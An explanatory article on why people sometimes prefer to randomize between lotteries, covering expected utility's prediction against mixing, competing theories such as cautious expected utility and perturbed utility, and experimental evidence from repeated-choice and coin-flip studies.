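# Preferences for randomization in choice under risk, and why people mix in dominated lotteries

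## Lotteries, mixtures and why expected utility leaves no reason to mix

A preference for randomization is a wish to leave a choice to chance. Economists and psychologists have repeatedly observed it in studies of choice under risk, where people know the possible prizes and their probabilities. People who face the same question several times often answer it differently, and some will take a coin flip over either of the options that the coin decides between. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, count Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiments among the classical demonstrations. The preference is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk, because under that theory nobody strictly prefers the coin flip to both options, whether they are cautious or like to gamble.

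In one laboratory task, a cage holds twenty balls, numbered 1 to 20. Bet A pays $25 if a ball numbered 1 to 15 is drawn, and $5 otherwise. Bet B pays $5 on balls 1 to 15 and $25 on balls 16 to 20. A person has to pick A or B twenty times, all on one screen. The experimenter then draws a ball for each pick, putting it back each time, and rolls a twenty-sided die to choose the one pick that pays. Many people put some of their picks on B, even though A gives a 0.75 chance of $25 and B only a 0.25 chance. In *Stable Randomisation* (Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, 2023), 84 people answered six questions of this kind, and 64% of them split their picks between the two bets in at least one question.

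### Lotteries and what they are worth

In this literature, a lottery is a list of money prizes with known probabilities. Bet A pays $25 with probability 0.75 and $5 with probability 0.25. Its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the prizes, is 0.75 × $25 + 0.25 × $5 = $20. Bet B has an expected value of $10.

Nobody has to judge lotteries by expected value, and most people don't. Expected utility theory allows for this with a utility function u, which attaches a number to every sum of money. A person then ranks lotteries by the average of those numbers instead of the average of the dollars. If p(x) stands for the probability that lottery p gives prize x, the value of the lottery is

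V(p) = Σ p(x) u(x),

where the sum runs over all the prizes. The theory requires u to rise with money (more is better) and leaves its shape open. The shape is where attitudes to risk come in. A risk-averse person likes a lottery less than its expected value paid for sure, a risk-neutral person likes it exactly as much, and a risk-seeking person likes it more. Within expected utility theory, as De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2015), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, set out, risk aversion amounts to a concave u, one that flattens so that each extra dollar adds less than the dollar before it.

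The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery, so it expresses the lottery's value to that person in dollars. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money. Then the expected utility of bet A is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2.236 = 4.309, and the sum whose square root is 4.309 is $18.57. This person would give up bet A, which is worth $20 on average, for any sure payment above $18.57. A risk-seeker whose utility is the square of the money would give it up only for more than $21.79.

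### When one lottery dominates another

Some comparisons don't depend on anyone's taste for risk. One lottery dominates another (first-order stochastic dominance) when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some level. For three prizes, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in the supplement to *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, require the better lottery to be at least as likely to pay the top prize and at least as likely to pay one of the top two, with a strict advantage on at least one of these conditions. With only two prizes, the lottery with the bigger chance of the larger prize dominates. So bet A dominates bet B, and since u rises with money, everyone who maximizes expected utility prefers A.

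First-order dominance compares the probabilities of prizes, regardless of which ball brings which prize. A stricter test compares the prizes ball by ball. A new bet C, which pays $25 on balls 1 to 5 only, illustrates the difference.

| | Balls 1–5 | Balls 6–15 | Balls 16–20 | Chance of $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $25 | $25 | $5 | 0.75 |
| Bet B | $5 | $5 | $25 | 0.25 |
| Bet C | $25 | $5 | $5 | 0.25 |

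B and C are the same lottery, since each gives one chance in four of $25. But A dominates C state by state, because it never pays less, whichever ball comes out, and pays $20 more on balls 6 to 15. A doesn't dominate B in this way, since if ball 18 comes out, B pays $25 and A pays only $5. Agranov and colleagues conjecture that people respond to this difference, mixing where the dominance lies only in the probabilities and refusing to mix where it holds ball by ball.

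### Why a mixture never beats its better part

A mixture is a lottery over lotteries that gives p with probability a and q with probability 1 − a. Someone who chooses p fifteen times and q five times, knowing that a die will select one of the twenty choices for payment, holds a mixture with a = 0.75. Mixing, or randomizing, means giving both options positive probability. People can do this by using a device such as a coin, or by answering differently when the same question is repeated.

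Working out what a mixture is worth takes one preliminary step. The chance of ending up with prize x is a p(x) + (1 − a) q(x), and a person who treats the two-stage gamble as the single lottery with those final probabilities is applying what economists call reduction. It looks like mere arithmetic. It is an assumption about people all the same, and Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, report that it fails empirically. With reduction in place, the central result follows in three lines:

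V(ap + (1 − a)q) = Σ [a p(x) + (1 − a) q(x)] u(x)

= a Σ p(x) u(x) + (1 − a) Σ q(x) u(x)

= a V(p) + (1 − a) V(q).

The value of the mixture is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so it can't exceed the value of the better part. If the person prefers p, the mixture's value is lower than p's by (1 − a)(V(p) − V(q)). This gap grows with 1 − a, the weight on q, so the best weight to put on q is zero.

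The derivation does not depend on the shape of u. Risk aversion means that u is concave in dollars, but mixing changes only probabilities, and V is linear in probabilities for any u. Expected utility therefore gives neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking people a reason to mix.

The one exception is when V(p) = V(q). Every mixture of the two then has the same value, so a coin flip neither helps nor hurts. An indifferent person wouldn't pay a cent for the coin, and a cent added to one of the options would end the indifference. Exact ties might explain occasional mixing, but they are a poor explanation for someone who mixes in question after question while the odds change.

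The same conclusion follows without any utility function from the independence axiom, which sets expected utility theory apart. The axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a person ranks p at least as high as q, and let the third lottery be p itself. Mixing p with p gives p, while mixing q with p gives ap + (1 − a)q, so p must rank at least as high as the mixture. If the third lottery is q instead, the same reasoning shows that the mixture must rank at least as high as q.

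That last property is called betweenness, and it is weaker than independence. Payró (2025), in *Mixture-betweenness*, credits Chew and Dekel with developing the idea of weakening independence this way in the 1980s. Lotteries over three fixed prizes can be drawn as points in a triangle, where the mixtures of any two lotteries lie on the straight segment joining them. As Burghart, Epper and Fehr put it, independence makes a person's indifference curves in this space linear and parallel. Betweenness keeps them straight but lets their slopes differ. Straight indifference curves are enough to leave no reason to mix, because no mixture on the segment between a worse lottery and a better one is then preferred to the better one.

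A mixture can be strictly better than each of its parts only if the indifference curves bend. They bend in the right direction when preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts and can be better than both. A strict preference for mixing therefore rules out more than expected utility theory. Agranov and colleagues list the other models it rules out because they satisfy betweenness, including weighted utility and Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, both of which economists devised to fix known failures of expected utility theory.

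### The twenty picks, worked out

Back to the cage. If a person puts k of the twenty picks on bet A and the rest on bet B, the overall chance of winning $25 is

(k/20) × 0.75 + (1 − k/20) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.025k.

Each pick that moves from A to B takes 2.5 percentage points off the chance of the large prize and 50 cents off the expected value. Fifteen picks on A and five on B give a 0.625 chance of $25 and an expected value of $17.50, against 0.75 and $20 for twenty picks on A. (Fifteen to five is also the ratio of the balls. Psychologists call this habit probability matching: betting on each outcome in proportion to its probability instead of always betting on the likelier one.)

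Three people with very different attitudes to risk would value the choices as follows. The figures are certainty equivalents.

| | Chance of $25 | Risk-averse (u = √x) | Risk-neutral (u = x) | Risk-seeking (u = x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty on A | 0.75 | $18.57 | $20.00 | $21.79 |
| Fifteen on A, five on B | 0.625 | $15.71 | $17.50 | $20.00 |
| All twenty on B | 0.25 | $8.57 | $10.00 | $13.23 |

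They assign different values to the same row but rank the rows in the same order. With two prizes the rankings must match, because the value of any lottery over $25 and $5 is u($5) plus the chance of $25 times the difference u($25) − u($5). Anyone who prefers $25 to $5 therefore wants the highest possible chance of $25.

When neither option dominates, risk attitude affects only which option a person should choose. In other questions, Agranov and colleagues offered a sure $15 against a gamble between $25 and $5, with the chance of $25 ranging from 0.55 to 0.80. The square-root person values the gamble at $14.11 when the chance is 0.55 and at $15.17 when it is 0.60, so this person should take the sure money all twenty times in the first question and the gamble all twenty times in the next. A more cautious person would switch to the gamble at a higher chance of $25 and a bolder one at a lower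 chance, but under expected utility theory none of them gains by mixing the two.

### Mixing is not splitting the stake

Much of the intuition in favour of mixing seems to come from the sound advice to spread one's money. Stake-splitting means dividing money between two gambles so that both pay out. Suppose one bet pays $25 on balls 1 to 10 and $5 on the rest, and another pays the reverse. Half a share in each pays $15 whichever ball is drawn. A coin toss between the two bets still leaves an even chance of $25 or $5. The square-root person values the half-shares at $15 but the coin toss at only $13.09, the same as either bet alone.

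De Giorgi and Mahmoud formally distinguish splitting, which averages the payoffs in each state of the world (here, for each ball), from mixing, which averages the probabilities and which they describe as "some additional randomization". Under expected utility, wanting to split among equally good gambles is equivalent to having a concave u, so risk-averse people have this preference and it makes sense for them. Theorists have built models on each of the two preferences. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) has an axiom under which a person who is indifferent between two portfolios with unknown odds prefers to hold some of each, while in the rival theories it discusses, that person prefers to receive one or the other by chance.

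Splitting could even be sensible if the experiment offered half a share in each of bets A and B. Together they would pay $15 on every ball, and a person cautious enough to prefer a sure $15 to bet A would be right to want them. But the experiment pays either $25 or $5, whatever the person chooses.

The payment rule ensures this, because if every pick paid, the twenty picks would form a portfolio. An Ohio State University overview of how its economists design incentives gives the example of someone who hates risk and chooses several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. This person may take the stock every time because a bundle of stocks can be fairly safe, and the answers would then misrepresent what the person thinks of any single stock. Suppose that all twenty picks in the cage experiment paid and depended on the same ball. Twenty picks on A would bring $500 on balls 1 to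 15 and $100 on the others. Moving five of them to B would change this to $400 and $200. That lowers the average payoff by $50 but doubles the lower payoff, and a cautious person might well accept the trade.

Paying one randomly chosen question removes this motive, because each pick has its own face of the die. Changing the seventh pick from A to B alters only what the person gets if the die shows 7. So anyone who prefers A to B in a single choice, and who respects state-by-state dominance across the faces of the die, will pick A all twenty times. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces this payment method to Leonard Savage's 1954 book, where Savage credits W. Allen Wallis and notes that Maurice Allais had used it too. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that if dominance of this kind is the only assumption, paying one random question is essentially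 the only scheme that gives people reason to answer each question truthfully.

The proof rests on that assumption, which matters for mixing because, as Healy points out, respect for dominance across the die, together with reduction, implies independence. A person who reduces compound lotteries and strictly prefers a mixture must therefore violate dominance across the die. Such a person can use the die to mix, by picking each bet some of the time on a screen. Feldman and Rehbeck explicitly interpret repeated choices this way, treating each answer as an independent draw from the person's preferred distribution.

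Outside expected utility theory, the rule can also distort answers. Healy gives an example that goes back to Charles Holt. Someone prefers a sure $2 to an even chance of $3 or nothing, and prefers that gamble to a sure $1. The experimenter asks for a choice between the gamble and $1, then between the gamble and $2, and pays one of the two at random. Truthful answers leave a one-in-four chance of nothing. Falsely choosing the $1 gives an even chance of $1 or $2, which some people who give extra weight to bad outcomes will prefer. Presentation also matters. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated Decisions*, restored truthful incentives for a list of choices by shuffling the rows and showing each on its own screen. A person with expected-utility preferences still has no reason to pick bet B.

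### Four explanations

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) sorts most existing models of why people mix into three groups, and research on probability matching adds a fourth. People may want the mixture itself, because their preferences are convex and they prefer some blend of the two options to either one. They may have a settled ranking but value the options with random noise each time they choose, so that they occasionally choose the worse one, most often when the gap between them is small. They may be unsure which option they prefer, and spread their choices because their preferences don't determine a choice. Or they may be making a mistake, such as matching their bets to the odds or hedging where there is nothing to hedge.

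## The view that people want the mixture itself: the theories

On this view, a person who answers the same question differently on two occasions may be doing so to get a mixture of the two options, which they consistently rank above either one. The different answers need not reflect a mistake or a change of mind. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, describes choice as "purposely noisy" under this view and "noisily purposeful" under the rival view, which attributes the variation to noisy valuation and dominates the experimental literature.

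The economist Mark Machina is the best-known advocate of the first position. In *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (1985), he argued that people's random choices come from fixed preferences.

### Machina's argument

The argument is easiest to follow in the triangle of lotteries over three prizes, say $0, $10 and $20. The horizontal axis shows the chance of $0, the vertical axis shows the chance of $20, and the remaining probability is the chance of $10. Lotteries improve towards the top left. Someone who can mix two lotteries can choose any point on the line segment between them.

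A shopper with a fixed budget for bread and cheese usually buys some of each, because indifference curves for bread and cheese bend. Machina suggests that indifference curves for lotteries may bend too. Ryan explains that if they bend the same way, a person may strictly prefer one particular mixture to either lottery and to every other mixture. If the best mixture is 70:30, this person will pick the first lottery about seven times in ten when asked repeatedly.

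If someone picks p over q 90% of the time, the rival school infers that they like p much better. Machina infers that they most prefer a mixture of 90% p and 10% q, and the best mixture depends on how well the two lotteries complement each other. Machina therefore expected choice frequencies to break seemingly common-sense rules. For example, a person with a consistent ranking of lotteries might choose p over q at least half the time and q over r at least half the time, yet choose p over r less than half the time.

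An example from Machina (1989), retold by Dong and Liu (2019) in *Stochastic Choice*, illustrates why someone might have such preferences. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either of them, because the coin gives each child a chance.

The example also helps explain why someone who prefers a coin toss to both options would accept its result. Once the coin has landed, the person is left with one of the inferior options and ought to want another toss, and so on after each toss. The mother can accept the result because the losing child had a fair chance, and that remains true after the toss. Dong and Liu describe this as relaxing consequentialism, roughly the assumption that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Anyone who explains mixing by bent curves must also relax it,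 or else suppose that something makes the toss final, such as an experimenter who pays out and ends the session.

### Caution about one's own tastes

Fairness between children doesn't explain why a person would mix two money gambles. The most developed answer for money comes from Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*. They describe a person who is unsure how to value a gamble and who has a whole set W of utility functions in mind. All of these functions agree that more money is better, but they disagree about risk. For each lottery the person works out the certainty equivalent under every function in the set and goes by the smallest:

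V(p) = min c(p, v) over all v in W,

where c(p, v) is the certainty equivalent of lottery p under the utility function v. Their illustration is an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. Someone may find any value from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible, but will pay at most $3,500.

Drafts of *Deliberately Stochastic* build on this with a theory of choice called cautious stochastic choice. The person considers the options on the menu and every possible mixture of them, and picks whichever has the highest V.

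This example shows how a person can prefer a coin flip between two lotteries to either lottery alone. Lottery p pays $9 with probability 0.9 and $19 with probability 0.1. Lottery q pays $11 with probability 0.9 and $1 with probability 0.1. Both pay $10 on average. The person considers two utility functions. The first, v1, equals the dollar amount up to $11, and each dollar beyond that adds half a point. The second, v2, equals the dollar amount from $9 up, and each dollar below $9 subtracts a point and a half.

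Under v1, the $19 prize counts as 15, so p is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 15 = 9.6. Under v2, the $1 prize counts as −3, so q is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.6. p under v2 and q under v1 are both worth 10, because p has no prize below $9 and q has none above $11.

| | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent under v1 | Certainty equivalent under v2 | V (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery p | $10 | $9.60 | $10.00 | $9.60 |
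| Lottery q | $10 | $10.00 | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| Coin toss between them | $10 | $9.80 | $9.80 | $9.80 |

Each lottery has one weakness, which lowers its value under only one of the two utility functions, and the coin toss halves the exposure to both weaknesses. If a is the weight on p, the mixture is worth 10 − 0.4a under v1 and 9.6 + 0.4a under v2. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at a = 0.5. This person would pay up to 16 cents for the coin toss, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would pay nothing.

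Both utility functions in the example are concave, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person with such a set of utility functions is risk-averse in the ordinary sense. The person prefers the coin flip because they doubt their own valuation and the mixture is less sensitive to that doubt, not because the flip reduces risk. It leaves the average at $10 and spreads the outcome over four prizes instead of two.

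### Telling caution from changing tastes

Suppose that another person has the same two utility functions but uses only one at a time, chosen at random with equal probability. This is a random utility model, a standard account of variable choice. This person takes q under v1 and p under v2, so over many repetitions they pick each lottery half the time. The cautious person does the same, so we can't tell the two people apart from their choices between p and q.

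A third option can distinguish the person with changing tastes from the cautious person. Suppose the menu contains only p and a sure $9.70. The person with changing tastes takes p whenever v2 applies, which is half the time. The cautious person never takes p, because it is worth only $9.60 to them. If q is added, the person with changing tastes still takes p half the time, but the cautious person switches from the $9.70 to the even mixture of p and q, so the frequency with which they choose p rises from zero to one half.

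That jump violates a property called Regularity, which requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Random utility models always satisfy it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, prove that people who mix on purpose must violate it somewhere, provided that their preferences are continuous and they don't mix only to break ties. As in the example, this is because p and q are attractive together but unattractive alone. In a 2017 draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a similar example with unequal weights, in which a sure $3 is better than either of two lotteries but worse than a mixture of them with weights 14/39 and 25/39.

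Their theorem doesn't depend on the cautious formula. It covers anyone who ranks lotteries in a stable way, respects dominance, and picks the best mixture available. Such a person cares only about the final probabilities of the prizes (the reduction assumption) and mixes to reach better ones, not because they enjoy randomness itself. So if an experimenter adds a lottery with the same final probabilities as a mixture that was already available, the person should end up with the same distribution of prizes as before. The person will also never give weight to a dominated option, so it is a serious problem for the theory when people do.

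### The connection with Allais

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues devised cautious expected utility to explain a family of choices in which people give extra weight to certainty, rather than to explain mixing. These choices are named after the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the sure 3,000 must also take the 25% chance of 3,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested 95 people, and more than half took the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000.

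Two utility functions are enough to produce the switch. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use −exp(−0.0002x) and x to the power 0.8, and the person values each gamble by whichever function gives the lower figure. For the 80% gamble, that is the first function, which gives about 2,904, so the person chooses the sure 3,000. In the second pair, the second function gives the lower figures, about 535 for the 20% chance and 530 for the 25% chance, so the person chooses the 20% chance. Caution affects only the value of gambles, because 3,000 for certain is worth 3,000 under every utility function.

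The axiom behind the theory, negative certainty independence, requires that if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it stays at least as good after both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose p and q are equally good, each worth a sure $x. Since p is as good as $x, half p and half q is at least as good as half $x and half q. Since q is as good as $x, that in turn is at least as good as half $x and half $x, which is $x. The mixture of p and q is therefore at least as good as either one, so preferences are convex.

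Considering a mixture at least as good is weaker than strictly preferring it. In a May 2018 draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that cautious people with finitely many utility functions strictly prefer to mix in some choices if and only if they also show the certainty bias in some choices. This prediction has some support. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) found that people whose answers varied were also more prone to Allais-type choices. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, have since used the same idea to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it.

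Under cautious expected utility, however, a person gains nothing by mixing a lottery with any sure sum, even its own certainty equivalent. By the utility function that gives the lottery its lowest value, the mixture is worth no more than the better of its two parts, and V can't be higher than that. In the example, mixing p with the sure $9.70 only lowers the value towards $9.60. A cautious person should therefore mix p with q but never, except at a tie, mix a gamble with cash. Yet Agranov and Ortoleva, in their 2022 overview, describe people who want to mix an even-chance gamble with a wide range of sure sums, which this form of caution alone can't explain.

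### Other departures from expected utility

Allais-type choices don't imply mixing in general. Betweenness models allow these choices because the slope can change from one indifference curve to the next, but each curve is straight, so people gain nothing by mixing. Ryan describes the general version, Eddie Dekel's implicit expected utility. Each indifference curve in it looks like that of an expected-utility maximizer, but the utility function may change between curves. Gul's disappointment aversion, one of these models, can even satisfy the certainty axiom above. However, representing it takes infinitely many utility functions, a case that the theorem linking Allais-type choices to mixing therefore excludes.

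Under rank-dependent utility, the most popular alternative to expected utility, people can like or dislike mixing. They distort probabilities through a function f that rises from 0 to 1. A lottery's value is the utility of the worst prize plus, for each step up to a better prize, the gain in utility times f of the chance of getting at least that better prize. Mixing two lotteries averages those chances. If f is concave, f of an average is at least the average of the f values, so mixing helps; if f is convex, the inequality reverses and mixing hurts.

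A person whose utility is the number of dollars and whose f is the square root treats a 0.25 chance as if it were 0.5, and so values both a sure $10 and a 0.25 chance of $20 at 10. A coin toss between them gives a 0.625 chance of at least $10 and a 0.125 chance of $20, and is worth 10 × 0.791 + 10 × 0.354 = 11.44. The toss is worth more because it creates a small chance of the top prize, and this person gives small chances extra weight. Someone who instead squares probabilities would value a sure $10 and a 0.707 chance of $20 equally, but would value a coin toss between them at only 8.54.

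People seem to combine the two shapes, inflating small probabilities and deflating large ones, and this common inverse-S form allows a strict preference for mixing some lotteries. The purely convex, pessimistic form explains the Allais choices by giving more weight to bad outcomes, but it also implies that people dislike randomizing. The correlation that Agranov and Ortoleva found therefore favors the cautious model over the pessimistic one, though it is much weaker evidence against the inverse-S form.

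Quadratic utility also allows a preference for mixing. In one version, a lottery's value is the product of two expected utilities. If lottery p has expected utilities of 2 and 4 and lottery q has 4 and 2, each is worth 8, while an even mixture has 3 and 3 and is worth 9. Dong and Liu report that when Enrica Carbone and John Hey fitted quadratic utility to the choices of 44 people in 1995, it described only one person's choices well.

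| Model | Can a mixture of two gambles beat both? | Can a mixture of a gamble and a sure sum beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No |
| Betweenness models (weighted utility, disappointment aversion) | No | No |
| Rank-dependent utility, pessimistic | No | No |
| Rank-dependent utility, inverse-S | Yes, in places | Yes, in places |
| Quadratic utility, strictly convex versions | Yes | Yes |
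| Cautious expected utility, finitely many utilities | Yes | No |

### A bonus for spreading one's choices

Another group of theories leaves expected utility alone and adds something to it. In the late 1950s the psychologist Sidney Siegel studied people who had to guess, over and over, which of two lights would come on. Siegel proposed that they get utility from correct guesses and also from varying their guesses, since always giving the same answer is dull. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, worked out a general model of this type. With two options A and B, the person chooses the probability a of picking A so as to maximize

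a u(A) + (1 − a) u(B) − c(a) − c(1 − a).

The first two terms are ordinary expected utility. The function c is strictly convex, so it penalizes putting all the probability on one option and favors spreading it.

Suppose that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and that c(a) is a times the natural logarithm of a. Always picking A scores 1. Picking each half the time loses half a point of utility but adds a bonus of 0.69, for a total of 1.19. The highest possible score is 1.31, from picking A 73% of the time. If A were worth 3, the best share for A would be 95%. These are the frequencies of the logit model, which is widely used in applied economics, usually to represent choice with random errors. If c(a) is instead a squared, the person stops mixing once the gap in utility reaches 2.

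One can fairly complain that the model explains nothing, because economists saw people spread their choices and then added a taste for spreading to the formula. This complaint is close to right for questions with two options. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, for these questions, the model fits the same data as the standard noise model, in which the chance of picking an option rises with its utility advantage over the other.

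With larger menus the complaint weakens, because the same function c has to serve for every option on every menu, which puts testable limits on behavior. If a person picks x more often than y from one menu, the same must hold on every menu that contains both. If x is chosen more often from one menu than from another, so must be any other option that appears on both. Even some respected models violate this second limit. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example using a probit model (utility plus normally distributed noise), in which one option's share rises from 45.3% on the first menu to 45.7% on the second, while another's falls from 9.5% to 9.0%. No function c can reproduce that. Perturbed utility also satisfies Regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. *Deliberately Stochastic* also holds that people want to mix, but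 its deliberate mixers must violate Regularity.

Even with large menus, the data can't settle the motive. Fudenberg and colleagues offer several readings of their formula. The function c may stand for a plain taste for randomizing. It may stand for the effort of being careful, in which case the "bonus" reflects the work of avoiding errors and the person doesn't want the mixture at all. Or it may come from doubt about one's own payoffs. In that case, each option's true utility is its known part plus an unknown shock, and the person imagines a hostile opponent who sets the shocks. The opponent faces a larger penalty for less favorable shocks, so it saves the least favorable ones for the options the person is most likely to pick. Spreading choices across options limits the harm the opponent can do. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this game and the formula produce the same choices. This third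 reading is close to cautious expected utility, so the bonus need not be an arbitrary addition. But a good fit can't show which reading is true. To find out, an experimenter has to offer people an explicit way to randomize and see whether they take it.

### Hedging, regret and responsibility

When Agranov and Ortoleva asked people why they had varied their answers, they typically cited hedging and diversification. Dong and Liu take these reasons almost literally. In their model, a person who picks one gamble with probability a and another with probability 1 − a evaluates the plan as if it paid the weighted average of the two prizes in every state. Such a person values a coin toss between two bets on opposite balls as highly as half a share in each, and so is averse to the risk in the draw of the ball but neutral towards the risk in their own coin toss. Dong and Liu call this behavior rational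 because the person maximizes a well-defined expectation. Anyone who thinks that only the final probabilities matter will say the person is confusing mixing with splitting a stake. One advantage of the model over cautious expected utility is that it allows a cautious enough person to put some weight on a dominated bet.

People may also toss a coin to reduce regret. Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker proposed a model whose key assumption is that people regret a wrong choice less if it was partly left to chance. In a simple version, options A and B are equally likely to be wrong, and a wrong choice causes regret R if it was made deliberately and a smaller regret r if it was made by coin toss. Before regret is counted, A is better than B by g. Tossing the coin instead of choosing A lowers the expected value by g/2 and the expected regret by (R − r)/2, so the person tosses whenever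 g is smaller than R − r. People would then toss a coin when the options are close in value and choose for themselves when one is much better. Noisy valuation predicts much the same pattern, but it doesn't explain why anyone would pay for a coin toss.

Agranov and Ortoleva describe the same research as a theory of responsibility aversion, in which people hand the decision to an outside device because they would rather not make it themselves. That motive is easy to confuse with Machina's because both lead people to toss a coin, but the two differ on whether it matters who does the randomizing. If only the final probabilities matter, as in Machina's account, a person can equally well toss a coin, alternate between the two options, or accept a single ready-made lottery with the same odds. For someone avoiding responsibility, alternating means making the decision several times, and accepting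 the ready-made lottery is itself another choice.

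## The view that people want the mixture itself: the evidence

If people vary their answers to get a blend of two options, they should keep doing so even when they know that the same question will come up three times in a row. People whose tastes drift, or who sometimes misjudge the options, have much less reason to change an answer they gave five seconds ago. Agranov and Ortoleva (Journal of Political Economy, 2017) built an experiment on this contrast, and much of the later work copies or extends it.

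### The same question, spaced out and in a row

Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles took part. Each of the ten questions offered two lotteries, and each lottery listed four payoffs in tokens worth 5 cents each, one payoff for each face of a four-sided die that a computer rolled. In three questions, one option dominated the other. In three "easy" questions, one option was clearly better without dominating. In four "hard" questions, neither option was clearly better, and students in a pilot had split about evenly and taken a long time to decide.

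The experiment had four parts:

1. Students answered all ten questions four times each, far apart and in mixed order, without any warning that questions would repeat. On one of the four occasions they could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the two lotteries.
2. Students decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a risky investment, which gave a measure of risk aversion. They then made the same decision for an investment whose odds came in two stages.
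3. Seven of the ten questions came back, each three times in a row, and the experimenters announced this beforehand.
4. Students answered Allais-type questions, then filled in a questionnaire.

One randomly chosen round from the first and third parts paid out.

| Question type | Option 1 (four equally likely payoffs) | Option 2 | Varied when spaced out | Varied when in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
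| Dominated | 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 12, 14, 16, 96 | 85, 85, 85, 85 | 1% | 6% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 45% | 45% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 51% | 38% |

In the first part, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. In the third part, 71% still did, even though they knew exactly what was coming. Almost all of this variation was in the hard questions. Between 33% and 51% of students varied their answers to each hard question, compared with at most 6% for any other question.

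Closeness in expected value doesn't explain why students varied their answers more often in the hard questions than in the dominated ones. In one dominated question, the options differed by only half a token on average, and 6% of students varied their answers. In one hard question, they differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39% varied their answers when the repetitions were spaced out. The dominated questions were very easy, though. In all three, the better option paid at least as much on every face of the die, so the students' consistency there is little evidence of how people choose when dominance lies only in the probabilities.

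Of the 80 students, 49 (61%) varied their answers both when the questions were spaced out and when they came in a row, but never in a dominated question. Another 18 (23%) varied their answers only when the questions were spaced out, and five never varied them.

### What the inference assumes

Changing tastes and noisy valuation each need an added assumption to predict that people will give the same answer three times in a row. For changing tastes, Agranov and Ortoleva assumed that whatever shifts a person's utility function, such as mood or new information, does not change across three consecutive screens. For noisy valuation, they used the drift diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence for one option or the other until the total crosses a threshold. They assumed that nobody collects more evidence on a question they have just answered.

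Under these assumptions, both accounts predict that answers will vary in the first part but not in the third, which the 61% figure contradicts. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that changing tastes could still explain the data if a new shock to tastes arrives with every screen, even when the person knows that the question is the same.

Response times give the assumption some support. When a hard question first appeared in the third part, the median student took 7 seconds. The second and third answers took 2 seconds each, about the time it takes to move a mouse and click, and no longer than in the dominated questions. In the first part, the second and third answers to hard questions still took 7 and 6 seconds. So students who faced the same question three times in a row didn't reconsider it each time. It is harder to tell whether they were following a plan, since acting on a fresh impulse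 also takes about 2 seconds. They weren't simply careless, because they answered the dominated questions just as fast and never varied their answers there. Other researchers have since reanalyzed the 2017 data to see how much noisy valuation can explain.

### Paying for a coin

The evidence from the coin flip doesn't depend on any assumption about consecutive screens. A person with changing tastes still has ordinary expected-utility preferences at each moment, so they should never pay to randomize. But 29% of the students bought the coin flip at least once: 24% did so in a hard question, 8% in an easy one and 4% in a dominated one. Changing tastes alone can't explain these students' choices. Noise still could, since a person who misjudges lotteries can also misjudge a coin flip between them. The 29% may understate the share of people who wanted a mixture, because anyone can pick at random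 in their head and save the 5 cents.

The questionnaire asked students why they had varied their answers in the third part. Two research assistants, who didn't know what the study was about, sorted the replies. Of the 52 students who had varied their answers and whose replies both assistants sorted the same way, 41 (79%) had done so on purpose. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a slip.

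That is good evidence against pure noise, but people can mix deliberately without wanting the mixture itself. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". Another wanted to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", which varying can't reliably do. Between 40% and 48% of the deliberate mixers, depending on the assistant, mentioned maximizing their earnings. Some of them may have wanted the better option and been wrong about how to get it. The replies were also unpaid and given after the choices, when people may offer neater reasons than they had at the time.

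### Higher stakes, later payments and other people's money

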